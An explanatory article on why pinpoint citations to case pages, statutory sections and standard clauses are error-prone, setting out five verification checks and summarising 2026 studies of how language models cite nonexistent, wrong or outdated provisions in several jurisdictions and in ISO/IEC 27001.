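# Why pinpoint citations to paragraphs, sections and clauses are especially error-prone

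## What a pinpoint reference is and how it can be wrong

A pinpoint citation, or pincite, gives the exact place in a source that the writer says supports a statement. The place can be a page of a journal article, a numbered paragraph of a judgment, a subsection of a statute or a clause of a technical standard. The part that gives this place is the locator. The part that identifies the work, such as a title, a case name or a DOI (the permanent number of an online article), is the source identifier. One part can be right while the other is wrong. For example, a lawyer may cite a real decision at a page that deals with something else, or an engineer may cite the right building code but the wrong clause.

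Authors and typists made such mistakes long before computers. The problem matters more now because people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft court filings, reports and papers, including the references. Some of these references are hallucinations, meaning content that a model presents as fact without basis in any source. In the best-known incident, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers relied on decisions that no court had issued. Searching a legal database exposes an invented decision but not a wrong page number for a real one, because the search still finds the decision.

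### The parts of a case citation

Court filings in the United States follow the Bluebook, a manual of citation forms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study of errors in legal citations, explain the system with one real case:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

- The names of the two parties, Aves and Shah, make up the case name.
- 997 is the volume.
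- F.2d is the reporter, the series of books that prints the decisions. Here it is the *Federal Reporter*, Second Series, which covers the federal appeals courts.
- 762 is the page on which the decision begins.
- 767 is the pinpoint page.
- 10th Cir. is the court, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit.
- 1993 is the year of the decision.

*Aves v. Shah* was a medical malpractice appeal over the birth of twins in Larned, Kansas. A jury had awarded the family more than $23 million, and the appeals court affirmed. A later decision about the payment of that judgment, reproduced on the website Syfert, reasonably cites the case for the affirmance without a pinpoint page, because the outcome belongs to the decision as a whole. A lawyer who cites the opinion for one point of law needs to give the page as well. The pinpoint page is therefore the only one of the citation's seven elements that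 changes with the claim.

A page number also identifies a passage only within a particular series. Martin (2013), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, a tutorial from Cornell's Legal Information Institute, reproduces the LexisNexis database's heading for the 1989 Supreme Court decision *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, which lists eight identifiers for the one opinion. The opinion begins on page 730 of volume 490 of the *United States Reports* and on page 2166 of volume 109 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*. A writer who takes the pinpoint page from one series and the volume from the other produces a reference that readers cannot follow.

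### Paragraphs, subsections, clauses and journal pages

Many Commonwealth courts avoid this difficulty by numbering the paragraphs of their judgments. According to *Practice directions* in the Law Gazette, the High Court and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales have issued judgments with numbered paragraphs and no page numbers since 11 January 2001. The direction gives a made-up example, *Smith v Jones* [2001] EWCA Civ 10 at [59], which means paragraph 59 of the tenth numbered judgment of 2001 from the Court of Appeal's Civil Division. When several judges write, the numbering continues from one to the next, and every later version of the judgment must keep the court's numbers.

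Lawyers call this form a neutral citation. It identifies a case and a passage in it even if no law report has printed the case, as the Inner Temple Library explains. ICLR's *Neutral Citation* records that the senior courts of most common law jurisdictions now have it. If a judgment has no paragraph numbers, the style guide in the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Pinpoint reference* cites the page instead. BAILII, a free database of British and Irish law, warns that it may have added some paragraph numbers itself and that readers should treat those as unofficial.

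A pinpoint reference to a statute can have several nested levels. One appellate brief in the Princeton dataset relies on section 1692a(6)(F)(iii) of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a US statute, for a rule about companies that service loans. Section 1692a contains definitions, and paragraph (6) defines "debt collector". Subparagraph (F) excludes certain people who collect debts for others, and clause (iii) applies that exclusion to debts that were not in default when the collector obtained them. A writer who drops one "i" from the numeral cites clause (ii) instead. Clause (ii) is a real provision on the same subject, but its test is whether the collector originated the debt.

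Citations to technical standards give an edition and a decimal clause number. Electropedia's *dated reference* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, cites "ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004, 11.2.1", which means clause 11.2.1 of the guide's 2004 edition. The next clause, 11.2.2, is the source for Electropedia's *undated reference* (2013), so an error of one in the last digit leads the reader to the opposite definition. If a regulation's reference to a standard is undated, later revisions of the standard apply automatically, but if it is dated, they apply only after someone amends the regulation.

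Journal citations usually use a page number as the locator. Most law reviews and academic journals number their pages through a whole volume, according to the Georgetown Law Library. Its example is an article by Dan Burk and Julie Cohen that begins on page 41 of volume 15 of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. A pinpoint to the article's seventh page would be 47, although a PDF viewer may show it as page 7. Outside law, many references have no locator to get wrong. American Psychological Association (APA) style requires a locator only for direct quotations and otherwise recommends one, according to Tilburg University, whose examples include one as specific as "Table 3, row 5, p. 34". For a source without page or paragraph numbers, Royal Roads University suggests a chapter title with a section heading, or a table number.

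In all these fields, one reason to give locators is to save readers work, such as reading a long judgment to check one sentence about it. Martin says the purposes of a legal citation include identifying the "document part" the writer means and giving the reader enough information to find it. In English courts, the Lord Chief Justice's *Practice Direction on the Citation of Authorities* (2001) requires an advocate who cites a case to state the proposition of law it supports and identify the relevant parts of the judgment.

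In statutes, standards and contracts, the locator also identifies the rule that the writer invokes. A page number in *Aves v. Shah* only gives a location, and a reader who finds nothing on page 767 can look through the rest of the opinion. "Section 1692a(6)(F)(iii)" is more like the name of a rule. A person who complies with the cited clause, or pleads it in court, has acted on that clause even if the author meant a different one.

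### Five checks

Liu and colleagues describe the verification of a legal citation as "a structured set of checks over each component" of it. The idea also applies to citations of standards and scientific papers. Five checks are enough, and their order matters because checking a subsection is pointless if the Act does not exist. Suppose a memo cites section 14(2)(b) of a fictional Act, the Harbour Lighting Act, No. 18 of 2011, for the claim that a harbour master who leaves a pier unlit must pay a fine.

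1. The existence check: is there such a source? The memo fails if no legislature ever passed a Harbour Lighting Act.
2. The match check: do the identifier and the name belong to the same work? The memo fails if Act No. 18 of 2011 is the Inland Fisheries Act and the Harbour Lighting Act has another number.
3. The location check: does the source contain the place? The memo fails if section 14 has only one subsection. Its locator is then a non-existent location, one that matches nothing in a real source.
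4. The version check: is this the text that applies? The memo fails if the pier went dark in 2022 and an amendment of 2019 had already moved the fine to section 16. This is a version error, a locator that is right for one edition or date of a text and wrong for the one that applies.
5. The support check: does the passage bear out the claim? The memo fails if section 14(2)(b) deals only with the height of lamps.

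A failed support check can mean two things. If the fine is one line further down, in section 14(2)(c), the memo has a misplaced pinpoint, a locator that exists in the right source but is not where the cited matter appears. The statement of law is true, and changing one letter corrects the citation. If no provision of the Act sets a fine, the memo makes an unsupported claim, one that the cited passage exists but does not support, and changing the locator cannot fix the citation. The cited passage looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the rest of the Act to tell them apart.

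Version errors are similarly awkward. After the 2019 amendment, section 14(2)(b) may well still exist but with different content. The location check then succeeds, and the error looks like an ordinary misplaced pinpoint until the reader notices the date. For technical standards, the correct version also depends on whether the regulation's reference is dated, because the edition that applies under an undated reference can change while the regulation stays the same. The wording of a judgment rarely changes after it is issued, so for case law the version check mostly means checking the case's later history. One brief in the Princeton dataset cites a 2004 decision, *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, and correctly notes that the court vacated the judgment on rehearing. Without that note, every number in the citation would still be right, but the reader would take a vacated judgment for good law.

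### How two taxonomies sort the errors

Two research groups published classifications of legal citation errors in 2026. Liu and colleagues defined five categories for case citations in US briefs. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese law and tests legal agents, which are language models that search for material and reason over several steps. Four of its 27 subclasses concern cited authority. The table compares both classifications with the five checks.

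| Check | Error | Liu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Invented source | Non-existent citation | Source fabrication |
| Match | Name and identifier of different works | Case name mismatch | No separate category |
| Location | Non-existent location | No separate category | Source fabrication |
| Version | Version error | No separate category | No separate category |
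| Support | Misplaced pinpoint | Incorrect pincite | Granularity error, or citation–content misapplication |
| Support | Unsupported claim | Content misrepresentation; verbatim misquote | Citation–content misapplication |

The Princeton categories include invented cases, mismatched names and incorrect pincites. Liu and colleagues illustrate a mismatched name with a filing that cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under 2019 WL 1396975, the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*. They define an incorrect pincite as one that refers to the right case but to a page that does not support the quotation or proposition. To build test material, they took correct citations from real briefs and replaced the pinpoint page with another number between the first page of the decision and the original pinpoint, for instance changing "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511". Every altered page therefore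 exists in the right opinion, so the test includes no pinpoints to non-existent locations. An altered page could also be correct by accident if the opinion makes the same point twice.

The taxonomy comes from real court filings, but there is little support for this category. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an Ohio case in which the attorney gave no pinpoint page and the court asked for one in future. The case shows that judges want pinpoint pages, but it is not an example of a wrong one.

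Their remaining two categories concern content. A content misrepresentation attributes a claim to a case that does not support it. A verbatim misquote puts quotation marks around words that do not appear in the case. In the test material, the change is as small as replacing "falls within those carve-outs" with "resides within those exclusions". The meaning stays the same, so the passage may still support the claim even though the quotation is false.

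Zhou and colleagues use the term "granularity error" only when a citation gives the correct statute and article number but the wrong paragraph, item or sub-item, such as Article 142, paragraph 2 instead of paragraph 1. They classify the statement that Article 1062 of China's Civil Code governs joint marital debts as citation–content misapplication, because that article governs joint marital property. The rule on debts is in Article 1064, so by the five checks this is also a misplaced pinpoint, but at the article level. Their example of source fabrication is "Article 1300" of the same code, which has only 1,260 articles. A figure for "fabricated sources" in this scheme can therefore include real statutes cited with article numbers that don't exist.

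Both groups call their categories hallucinations, but the categories describe the error, not its cause. For example, a person made the error in a Princeton collection brief from before the chatbot era, which cites volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter*, Third Series, for a case in volume 276.

### Citations from memory and from retrieved text

A language model writes piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. When it cites from memory, it produces the digits of a page or section number the same way, without opening the source. Retrieval looks up documents and gives the model their text, so it can copy the number instead of recalling it. This works only if the model finds the right document, the text shows the number, and the model reads it correctly.

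Zhou and colleagues have separate classes for tool-use failures. A tool-call error occurs when, for example, an agent passes the wrong article number to the lookup tool. Observation misuse occurs when the tool returns the right material but the agent misreads it, for example by using only the first of five relevant statutes or relying on a summary snippet instead of the full text. Liu and colleagues point out that free collections of US opinions sometimes lack the official page numbers. A model given the full text of *Aves v. Shah* without those numbers cannot locate the start of page 767.

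## Section and article numbers in statutes

Studies from 2026 show that models cite real but wrong sections of statutes much more often than non-existent ones. The best models almost never invent a section, even when they cite from memory. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that 15 models cited a wrong rule about 28 times as often as a non-existent one. Legislatures also rewrite statutes, so a correct section number can lead to a text that did not apply at the relevant time.

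### Provisions that do not exist

The best evidence on invented sections comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which uses 1,670 test cases built from decisions of Thailand's Supreme Court, Constitutional Court and Supreme Administrative Court. The cases cover 17 areas of law, from family law to government contracts. Each case gives the facts, the date of the decision and one or more questions. The model's answer must include how the court should decide, the reasons and the sections that settle the matter. AI models extracted the cases from the judgments, and human annotators checked every case against the original ruling.

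The researchers ran 33 models on 500 of these cases, which they keep secret so that no developer can train a model on them. Each model answered under three conditions:

- from memory, with only the question and the date;
- with a tool that searches the statutes in force on the date of the decision;
- with the text of the sections that the court relied on.

To find invented sections, the study checked citations against a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 Thai laws. It counted a citation as invented if the database did not contain the law or the law had no such section. It excluded citations that the database could not confirm or rule out, such as those to ministerial regulations. Real but obscure regulations were therefore never counted as invented, but the results provide little evidence of how well models cite regulations.

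These are the results from memory for the models whose figures Akarajaradwong and colleagues discuss:

| Model | Developer | Invented sections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 4 of 4,489 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.2% |
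| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | Z.ai | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | OpenThaiGPT | 23.8% |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | AI Singapore | 24.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | NVIDIA | 37.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | NVIDIA | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B | NVIDIA | 53.0% |

Claude Fable 5.1 cited about twelve sections per case and invented none. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about one in 2,000, but invented sections are no longer a practical problem for the best models, at least for Thai statutes. They remain a problem for small models that organisations can run on their own computers. More than half of the sections that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited do not exist. Extra training on legal material helped one model only slightly, as Z.ai's legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1% of the sections it cited,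 compared with 14.9% for the original.

The 33 models produced 19,815 invented citations in total. Of these, 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book, and 3,606, fewer than one in five, named a real law but a section that it does not have. Two of the Nemotron models produced most of the invented laws, so the split between the two types mainly describes weak models.

Searching prevents most citations to sections that do not exist. With the search tool, the rate of such citations fell from 44.3% to 0.5% for Nemotron 3 Nano and from 53.0% to 6.7% for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. For all 13 proprietary models, the rate rounded to zero. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the tool but never searched, and 19.2% of the sections it cited do not exist.

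### Real provisions that are the wrong ones

A database lookup does not catch a real section cited for the wrong rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore also compared the sections a model cited with those the court relied on. They measured citation precision, the share of the model's cited sections that the court relied on, and citation recall, the share of the court's sections that the model cited.

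With the search tool, Claude Fable 5.1 had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.39. Gemini 4 Carbon was similar, at 0.87 and 0.41. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance, with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.61. The best models find most of the relevant sections but also cite many irrelevant ones.

A section can be relevant even if the court did not need it, so a precision of 0.39 does not mean an error rate of 61%. In answers that cited all of the court's sections and at least as many others, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's, and these answers scored above the model's average. Low precision may therefore reflect thoroughness as much as error, and the Thai figures cannot show how often a good model cites the wrong section.

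The same comparison looks worse for weak models. When SEA-LION v4.8 30B cited sections from memory, about three quarters of them existed, but its average precision across all 1,670 cases was only 0.046. The average is lower partly because answers that the scoring program could not read count as zero. Even so, knowing that three quarters of a model's citations exist shows very little about whether they are right.

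The scoring program also removes paragraph and sub-paragraph markers before matching, so an answer that cites the right section but the wrong paragraph gets full credit. For a provision with several nested levels, such as the definition of "debt collector" in US law, this would hide errors that change the rule being cited.

Manrique and colleagues measured citations to wrong provisions more directly. They wrote 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law, and legal experts reviewed them. The 15 models answered from memory, without internet access. To analyze the citations, the researchers took 350 questions that called for written answers. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted every numbered norm cited in the answers into three groups: correct norms, norms that do not exist, and wrong norms, which are real but do not back up the claim.

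Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% gave the wrong norm and 1.6% gave a norm that does not exist. Accuracy varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 was correct in 90.3% of its citations, while the older Nemotron 49B was correct in 23.1%. Weak models cited non-existent norms most often, and the rate reached 5.8% for Amazon's Nova Lite.

A "norm" in this study could be a whole law or a single article, and Manrique and colleagues do not say which they counted. They instructed the models to cite the relevant norm, article, law or case law. One model answer cites Article 889 of the Commercial Code, and another cites Article 23 of the Constitution together with the whole of Law 1755 of 2015. The 45.2% therefore probably includes citations to the wrong law as well as to the wrong article of the right law. It also combines misplaced pinpoints with unsupported claims, because the judge did not have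 to check whether another article contained the rule. The figure is good evidence that models often cite real but wrong authority, but it does not measure how often they get the article number wrong.

In the same study, four of the ten hardest written questions asked for the exact article of Law 2220 of 2022, Colombia's statute on conciliation, a form of dispute settlement outside court. One asked which article lists the requirements for becoming a conciliator (Article 28), and the 15 models' average score for correctness was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three, on the conciliator's duties, the matters open to conciliation and the duties of conciliation centres, averaged 0.10 each. The models did better on questions that asked them to explain the difference between two legal concepts, averaging 0.51.

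A legal expert and two students checked a sample of the answers the judge had assessed, without seeing its verdicts, and the students verified each cited norm individually. They agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge never flagged an answer whose citations the human team had found correct, so all the disagreements were errors it had missed. The true share of bad citations may therefore be higher than 46.8%.

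The division between wrong and non-existent norms is less reliable. Manrique and colleagues describe no lookup in a statute database like the Thai one, and without one a judge could classify an invented law as real. The 90.3% for GPT-5.4 should also be treated with caution because the model graded its own citations. The human check showed that it marked its own answers slightly more harshly than those of other models, but a model that gets an article number wrong when answering may repeat the error when grading.

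The models in the two studies also differ. The Colombian test included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 but none of the top models in the Thai table, and several of the models it tested were already old in 2026. The best models of late 2026 would probably do much better than 53.2%. But if the result for GPT-5.4 is roughly right, a model that hardly ever invents a norm can still give the wrong one in nearly a tenth of its citations.

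### Results from China and Japan

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 legal agents on 3,414 questions of Chinese law. Most of the agents had a tool that retrieves the full text of an article by its number. The agent with the fewest errors overall used Gemini 3.1 Pro and alternated between reasoning and tool calls. It still made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts, and in 87.9% it got something wrong about the law or its application to the facts.

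These rates cover many kinds of error, from a forgotten exception to an invented fact, so they are not rates for wrong paragraphs, or even for wrong citations. The choice of questions also raised the rates. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers had six models try each candidate question four times and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. An agent should make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

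On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct attempts still contained at least one legal error in the reasoning. So a correct conclusion doesn't guarantee that the article cited for it is correct. An AI judge did this grading too, and legal experts who checked a sample agreed with it in 86.9% of cases.

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, relied on a human reader instead. They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to three older models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered in three ways: with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with sample answers and the text of the relevant articles. A law school graduate checked all 189 answers and marked every false mention of a law or precedent.

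The models were much more reliable on statutes than on court decisions. The graduate found that 381 of their 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) were false, compared with 295 of their 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). A mention was false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if the answer's quotation contradicted the source. A bare reference to a real article on the wrong subject could pass, so 14.8% probably understates the share of unsuitable articles.

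The model o3 had the highest rate of false mentions. When it had only the question, 236 of its 681 mentions of laws and precedents combined (34.7%) were false. It also cited far more than the other models. GPT-4o made 103 mentions under the same condition, 12 of them false. Giving o3 the sample answers and the text of the relevant articles reduced its rate to 22.8%. For Claude 3 Opus, adding the articles to the sample answers reduced the rate from 17.6% to 5.1%. One person did all the marking, and the models are several generations old, so the comparison between statutes and precedents is more informative today than the rates themselves.

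### Amended and repealed law

Unlike the earlier errors, a version error depends on when the events took place, because courts generally apply the law in force at the time. To measure how often this could matter, Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions, some as old as 1935, with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 of the decisions (50.7%), the legislature had since amended or repealed at least one cited section.

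The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court and 23.3% for the appeal court for specialised cases, whose decisions in the collection go back only to 2016. These figures include every decision that cites at least one changed section. In the 1,670 test cases, 65% of the cited sections have the same text today, although 71% of the cases cite at least one that does not.

Old judgments are only part of the explanation, because half of the decisions from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. Of the 1,031 acts the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 567 amended or repealed an earlier act. The same research group had published another set of legal questions based on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in that set no longer matched the law, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage.

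#### The sister's claim

One of the test cases shows how a correct section number can lead to the wrong answer. A woman with social security insurance died with no husband, children or living parents, and she had not named a beneficiary. Her sister claimed the lump sum that the Social Security Fund pays for old age. A labour court held that the money was part of the woman's estate and passed to her legal heirs, who would have included the sister.

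In 2014 the Supreme Court disagreed. Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act lists the relatives who can receive the money. The list did not include siblings, so the sister got nothing. "Quater" is Latin for "four times" and marks a section that the legislature inserted after section 77 without renumbering the rest.

The legislature later added a paragraph to the section. If none of the listed relatives exists, the money now goes to full siblings first, then to half siblings, grandparents and others. A model that uses the amended text will put the sister first in line, which is correct for a death today but wrong for this case.

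The citation in the wrong answer fails only the version check, because the current section 77 quater does let siblings receive the money. The dates are also easy to confuse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues label the two texts 1999 and 2015 in an illustration, but in their data record they date the older version from 2002 and the current one from 2023. On either set of dates, the older text applied in 2014.

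#### What the wrong version costs

To measure the effect, the researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model the sections that the court had relied on, once in the version in force at the time and once in the current version. Each model answered all 1,670 cases three times with each version. Three AI judges marked the answers from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's official scheme, which covers both the verdict and the reasoning.

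| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment of the wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amendment of the rule at issue | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

Over all the amended cases, the loss was 0.25 points. The loss on repealed law has a different cause. The current statute book no longer contains the section, so the models had no text for it. These figures are averages over strong and weak models. The strongest lost more, because a model that makes better use of the text it receives also loses more when that text is wrong. Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

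The size of an amendment is a poor guide to its importance. After a divorce, the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and since 2025 it has referred to the spouses instead. This did not change the answer in the case that cited the section. In section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act, the legislature changed only a cross-reference. The old text protected certain buyers from "the two preceding sections" (114 and 115), while the new text protects them only from section 115. This reversed the answer in a case where a court had cancelled a buyer's purchase under section 114.

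Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning. On amended law, the models reached the court's verdict in 57.6% of answers with the current text and 59.2% with the right version. On repealed law, the figures were 53.9% and 58.4%. A reader who checks only the verdict would therefore notice few of these errors.

Checking section numbers would not help much either. When the rule had changed, the score fell by 0.45 points, but the measure that combines citation precision and recall fell by only 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The models mostly cited the same sections but relied on the wrong text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 collections of legal test questions from 19 jurisdictions. None grades models on whether they use the right version of the law, so good results on these tests do not show that a model avoids version errors.

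The experiment covered past cases and current texts. It did not measure the opposite risk, that a model asked about an event from last week will cite a section as it stood before an amendment.

A search tool can reduce version errors if it filters statutes by date. When the same 13 models searched the law in force at the time instead of the current law, their scores rose by 0.11 points on amended law and by 0.47 on repealed law. The gain was smaller than when the models received the right sections directly, because the tool often failed to find them. It found the court's sections 48% of the time in the historical collection and 40% in the current one, which no longer contains the repealed laws. The researchers recommend that developers of legal search tools keep repealed provisions in the collection and have the software select the date rather than rely on an instruction to the model.

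## Clause numbers in technical standards, building codes and contracts

A standards body may renumber a whole document in a new edition, so an old clause number can match nothing in the current text or match a different rule. Legislatures more often keep the existing section numbers when they amend a statute, which is how Thai law came to have a section 77 quater.

Researchers know far less about how AI models handle clause numbers than about how they handle statutes. No test of standards, building codes or contracts seems to be as large as the Thai study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, and most studies in these fields score only the model's answer.

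### Cross-references, annexes and local codes

The answer to a question about a building may be split between clauses in different documents. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the public's questions to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Someone asked about a floor of 1,015 square metres with an open-air corridor along one side, and whether the corridor counts as floor area in deciding if the floor is "windowless", a status that requires extra equipment such as sprinklers.

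Under Article 2 of the decree on fire-fighting systems, a floor is windowless if its usable openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of the floor area. For a floor of 1,015 square metres, the limit is about 34 square metres. But Article 2 takes its definition of floor area from Article 119(1)3 of another decree, under the Building Act, which measures from the centrelines of the walls. A citation to Article 2 alone is correct but omits the provision needed to calculate the limit.

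Korean fire rules have four levels: acts, enforcement decrees, enforcement rules and technical standards. Exact measurements tend to be in the technical standards, the lowest level, but people's questions often share wording with the acts, the highest. Some of the content is also hard for software to read, because about 2% of the provisions Chae and colleagues collected contain tables or formulas that the official website shows as images, and the detailed annexes are PDF files.

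Building codes also vary by place. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Clarifying Engineer of Record and Insurance Consultant Responsibilities*, an engineer who repairs an existing building in Los Angeles may need the International Existing Building Code, California's code and the city's own. A clause number is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which code it belongs to.

Models do better when the prompt identifies which code applies. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code, with and without Hong Kong named in the prompt. Accuracy was lower without the name in 12 of 14 set-ups (two models ran both with and without extended reasoning), and xAI's Grok-4's accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. The researchers scored the chosen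 options, not clause numbers, so this is only indirect evidence that models confuse one code with another.

### One security control in two editions

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its Annex A lists safeguards, called controls, that an organisation can adopt, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to apply them. ISO published a new edition of 27001 on 25 October 2022, with Annex A revised to follow the new edition of 27002, according to the International Accreditation Forum's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023).

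The 2022 revision of ISO/IEC 27001 reduced the number of controls from 114 to 93. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* reports 11 new controls and 56 old ones merged into 24. The other 58 old controls stayed separate but got new numbers.

One of these is segregation of duties, which means that no one person should control every step of a sensitive task, such as both requesting and approving a payment. In the 2013 edition it is control A.6.1.2. In the 2022 edition it is control 5.3, which people often write as A.5.3. The full correspondence is in Annex B of ISO/IEC 27002:2022, as Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, points out. The security company DeepSeas (2024) reproduces part of it, and the certification body NQA gives the same matches in NQA's *ISO 27002:2017*, a mapping tool:

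| Control | 2013 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for information security | A.5.1.1 and A.5.1.2 | 5.1 |
| Information security roles and responsibilities | A.6.1.1 | 5.2 |
| **Segregation of duties** | **A.6.1.2** | **5.3** |
| Management responsibilities | A.7.2.1 | 5.4 |
| Contact with authorities | A.6.1.3 | 5.5 |

If an audit report cites "ISO 27001, A.6.1.2" without a year, a reader who knows both the 2013 and 2022 editions can tell that it refers to the older one, because the 2022 controls have two-part numbers. "ISO 27001, A.6.1" is harder to resolve because that number exists in both editions. In the 2013 edition, it is a heading, "Internal organisation", that covers segregation of duties and several other controls. In the 2022 edition, it is a control on screening job candidates. Looking up the number therefore does not show which one the writer meant.

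Leaving out the letter causes another problem, because the main text of the standard has its own clause 5.1. ANSI notes that the revision added a note to that clause to clarify the word "business". Control 5.1 in the annex covers security policies. A reference to "ISO/IEC 27001:2022, 5.1" has the right year but can still send the reader to the wrong 5.1.

The year in a standard's name can be confusing. The Indian edition of ISO/IEC 27002:2013 has the same text but dates from 2018, according to India's standards bureau, BIS, while NQA labels the old edition "2017". Hong Kong's fire code is still called the Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011, although Qiu and colleagues used its 2024 version. ISO first drafted the new Annex A as an amendment to the 2013 edition of 27001, but had to publish a new edition because of a limit on the number of separate amendments, according to the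 International Accreditation Forum. Without that limit, "ISO/IEC 27001:2013, Annex A" could have meant either set of numbers.

Old control numbers remain in use after a standard is revised. *A Semantic Model for Audit of Cloud Engines* (2025), published three years after the revision, links a method of access control to "ISO 27001 control A.9.4.1" without giving the edition beside it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Prepare for ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, the old controls ran from A.5 to A.18 and the new ones are in clauses 5 to 8, so the current edition has no control A.9.4.1. The number is correct if the citation refers to the 2013 edition. Training data that includes papers like this one contains both numbering systems, often without the years needed to tell them apart.

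In 2022, South Korea split its National Fire Safety Code into a performance code and a technical code. Chae and colleagues report that search engines often still rank pages about the old code highest, and that models such as GPT-4o, trained mostly on older text, often give obsolete standards. They therefore built a collection of the rules in force on 30 April 2025.

Developers can reduce the confusion by storing each clause with its version. *CellSecInspector* (2025), a tool that looks for security flaws in mobile network standards, keeps the specification number, release and clause number together and gives all three to the model with each excerpt, so the model does not have to infer the edition.

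### Standards behind a paywall

Anyone can read a statute online, but ISO sells most of its standards, which makes their clause numbers harder to check. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming tool, has an appendix that maps the book's controls to 17 outside frameworks. The handbook marks its ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A numbers "UNVERIFIED" because only secondary summaries of the standard were available, and it advises readers to check them against their own copy before an audit. It confirms the numbers for several other frameworks, including those of the US standards institute NIST, from primary or publisher sources.

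The official table of old and new control numbers is in the paid standard too. Companies such as DeepSeas and NQA, which sell related services, publish free versions. These agree on segregation of duties but give different years for the old edition. A model that searches the open web is likely to find pages like these instead of the standard.

Readers without a copy of a paywalled standard cannot check that a cited clause exists or that it supports the claim, whereas a free database of court decisions at least contains the text of the opinion, even if it lacks page numbers. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises engineers who ask an AI model design questions to have the relevant code or standard at hand and to check that any equation in the answer appears in it, because models often produce equations that do not exist.

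### Tests on codes and standards

The conference paper *Evaluating LLM Accuracy in Referencing Danish Building Regulations* (Lauritzen, Gade and Fauth, 2025) is directly about references to a building code. The other studies here measure something close to the accuracy of clause numbers, or only the accuracy of answers.

In the second part of a Hong Kong study by Qiu and colleagues, architects and fire engineers judged written answers from five set-ups, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Accurate answers scored 100, and answers with a real but irrelevant clause scored 80. Answers scored 60 if they left out critical information, 30 if they contained fabricated content, and 0 if they showed a fundamental misunderstanding of the rules.

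The average scores for accuracy ranged from 57 to 66. Wrong clause citations cannot be the main reason for these low scores, since an answer with only that fault still received 80. Qiu and colleagues do not report how often the experts put answers in that category. The scoring treats a wrong clause as less serious than an omission, which is reasonable if the advice is otherwise correct, but less so if the reader then relies on the clause.

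Chae and colleagues tested whether search software finds the right provisions. They used 876 real questions to the fire agency, whose officers had cited the relevant rules in their replies. An ordinary keyword search found 23% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. The best method, which also followed the cross-references between provisions, found 55%. Even with the best method, a model that relied on the first ten results would lack many of the provisions it needed to cite. The test did not cover the provision numbers that a model then writes in its answer.

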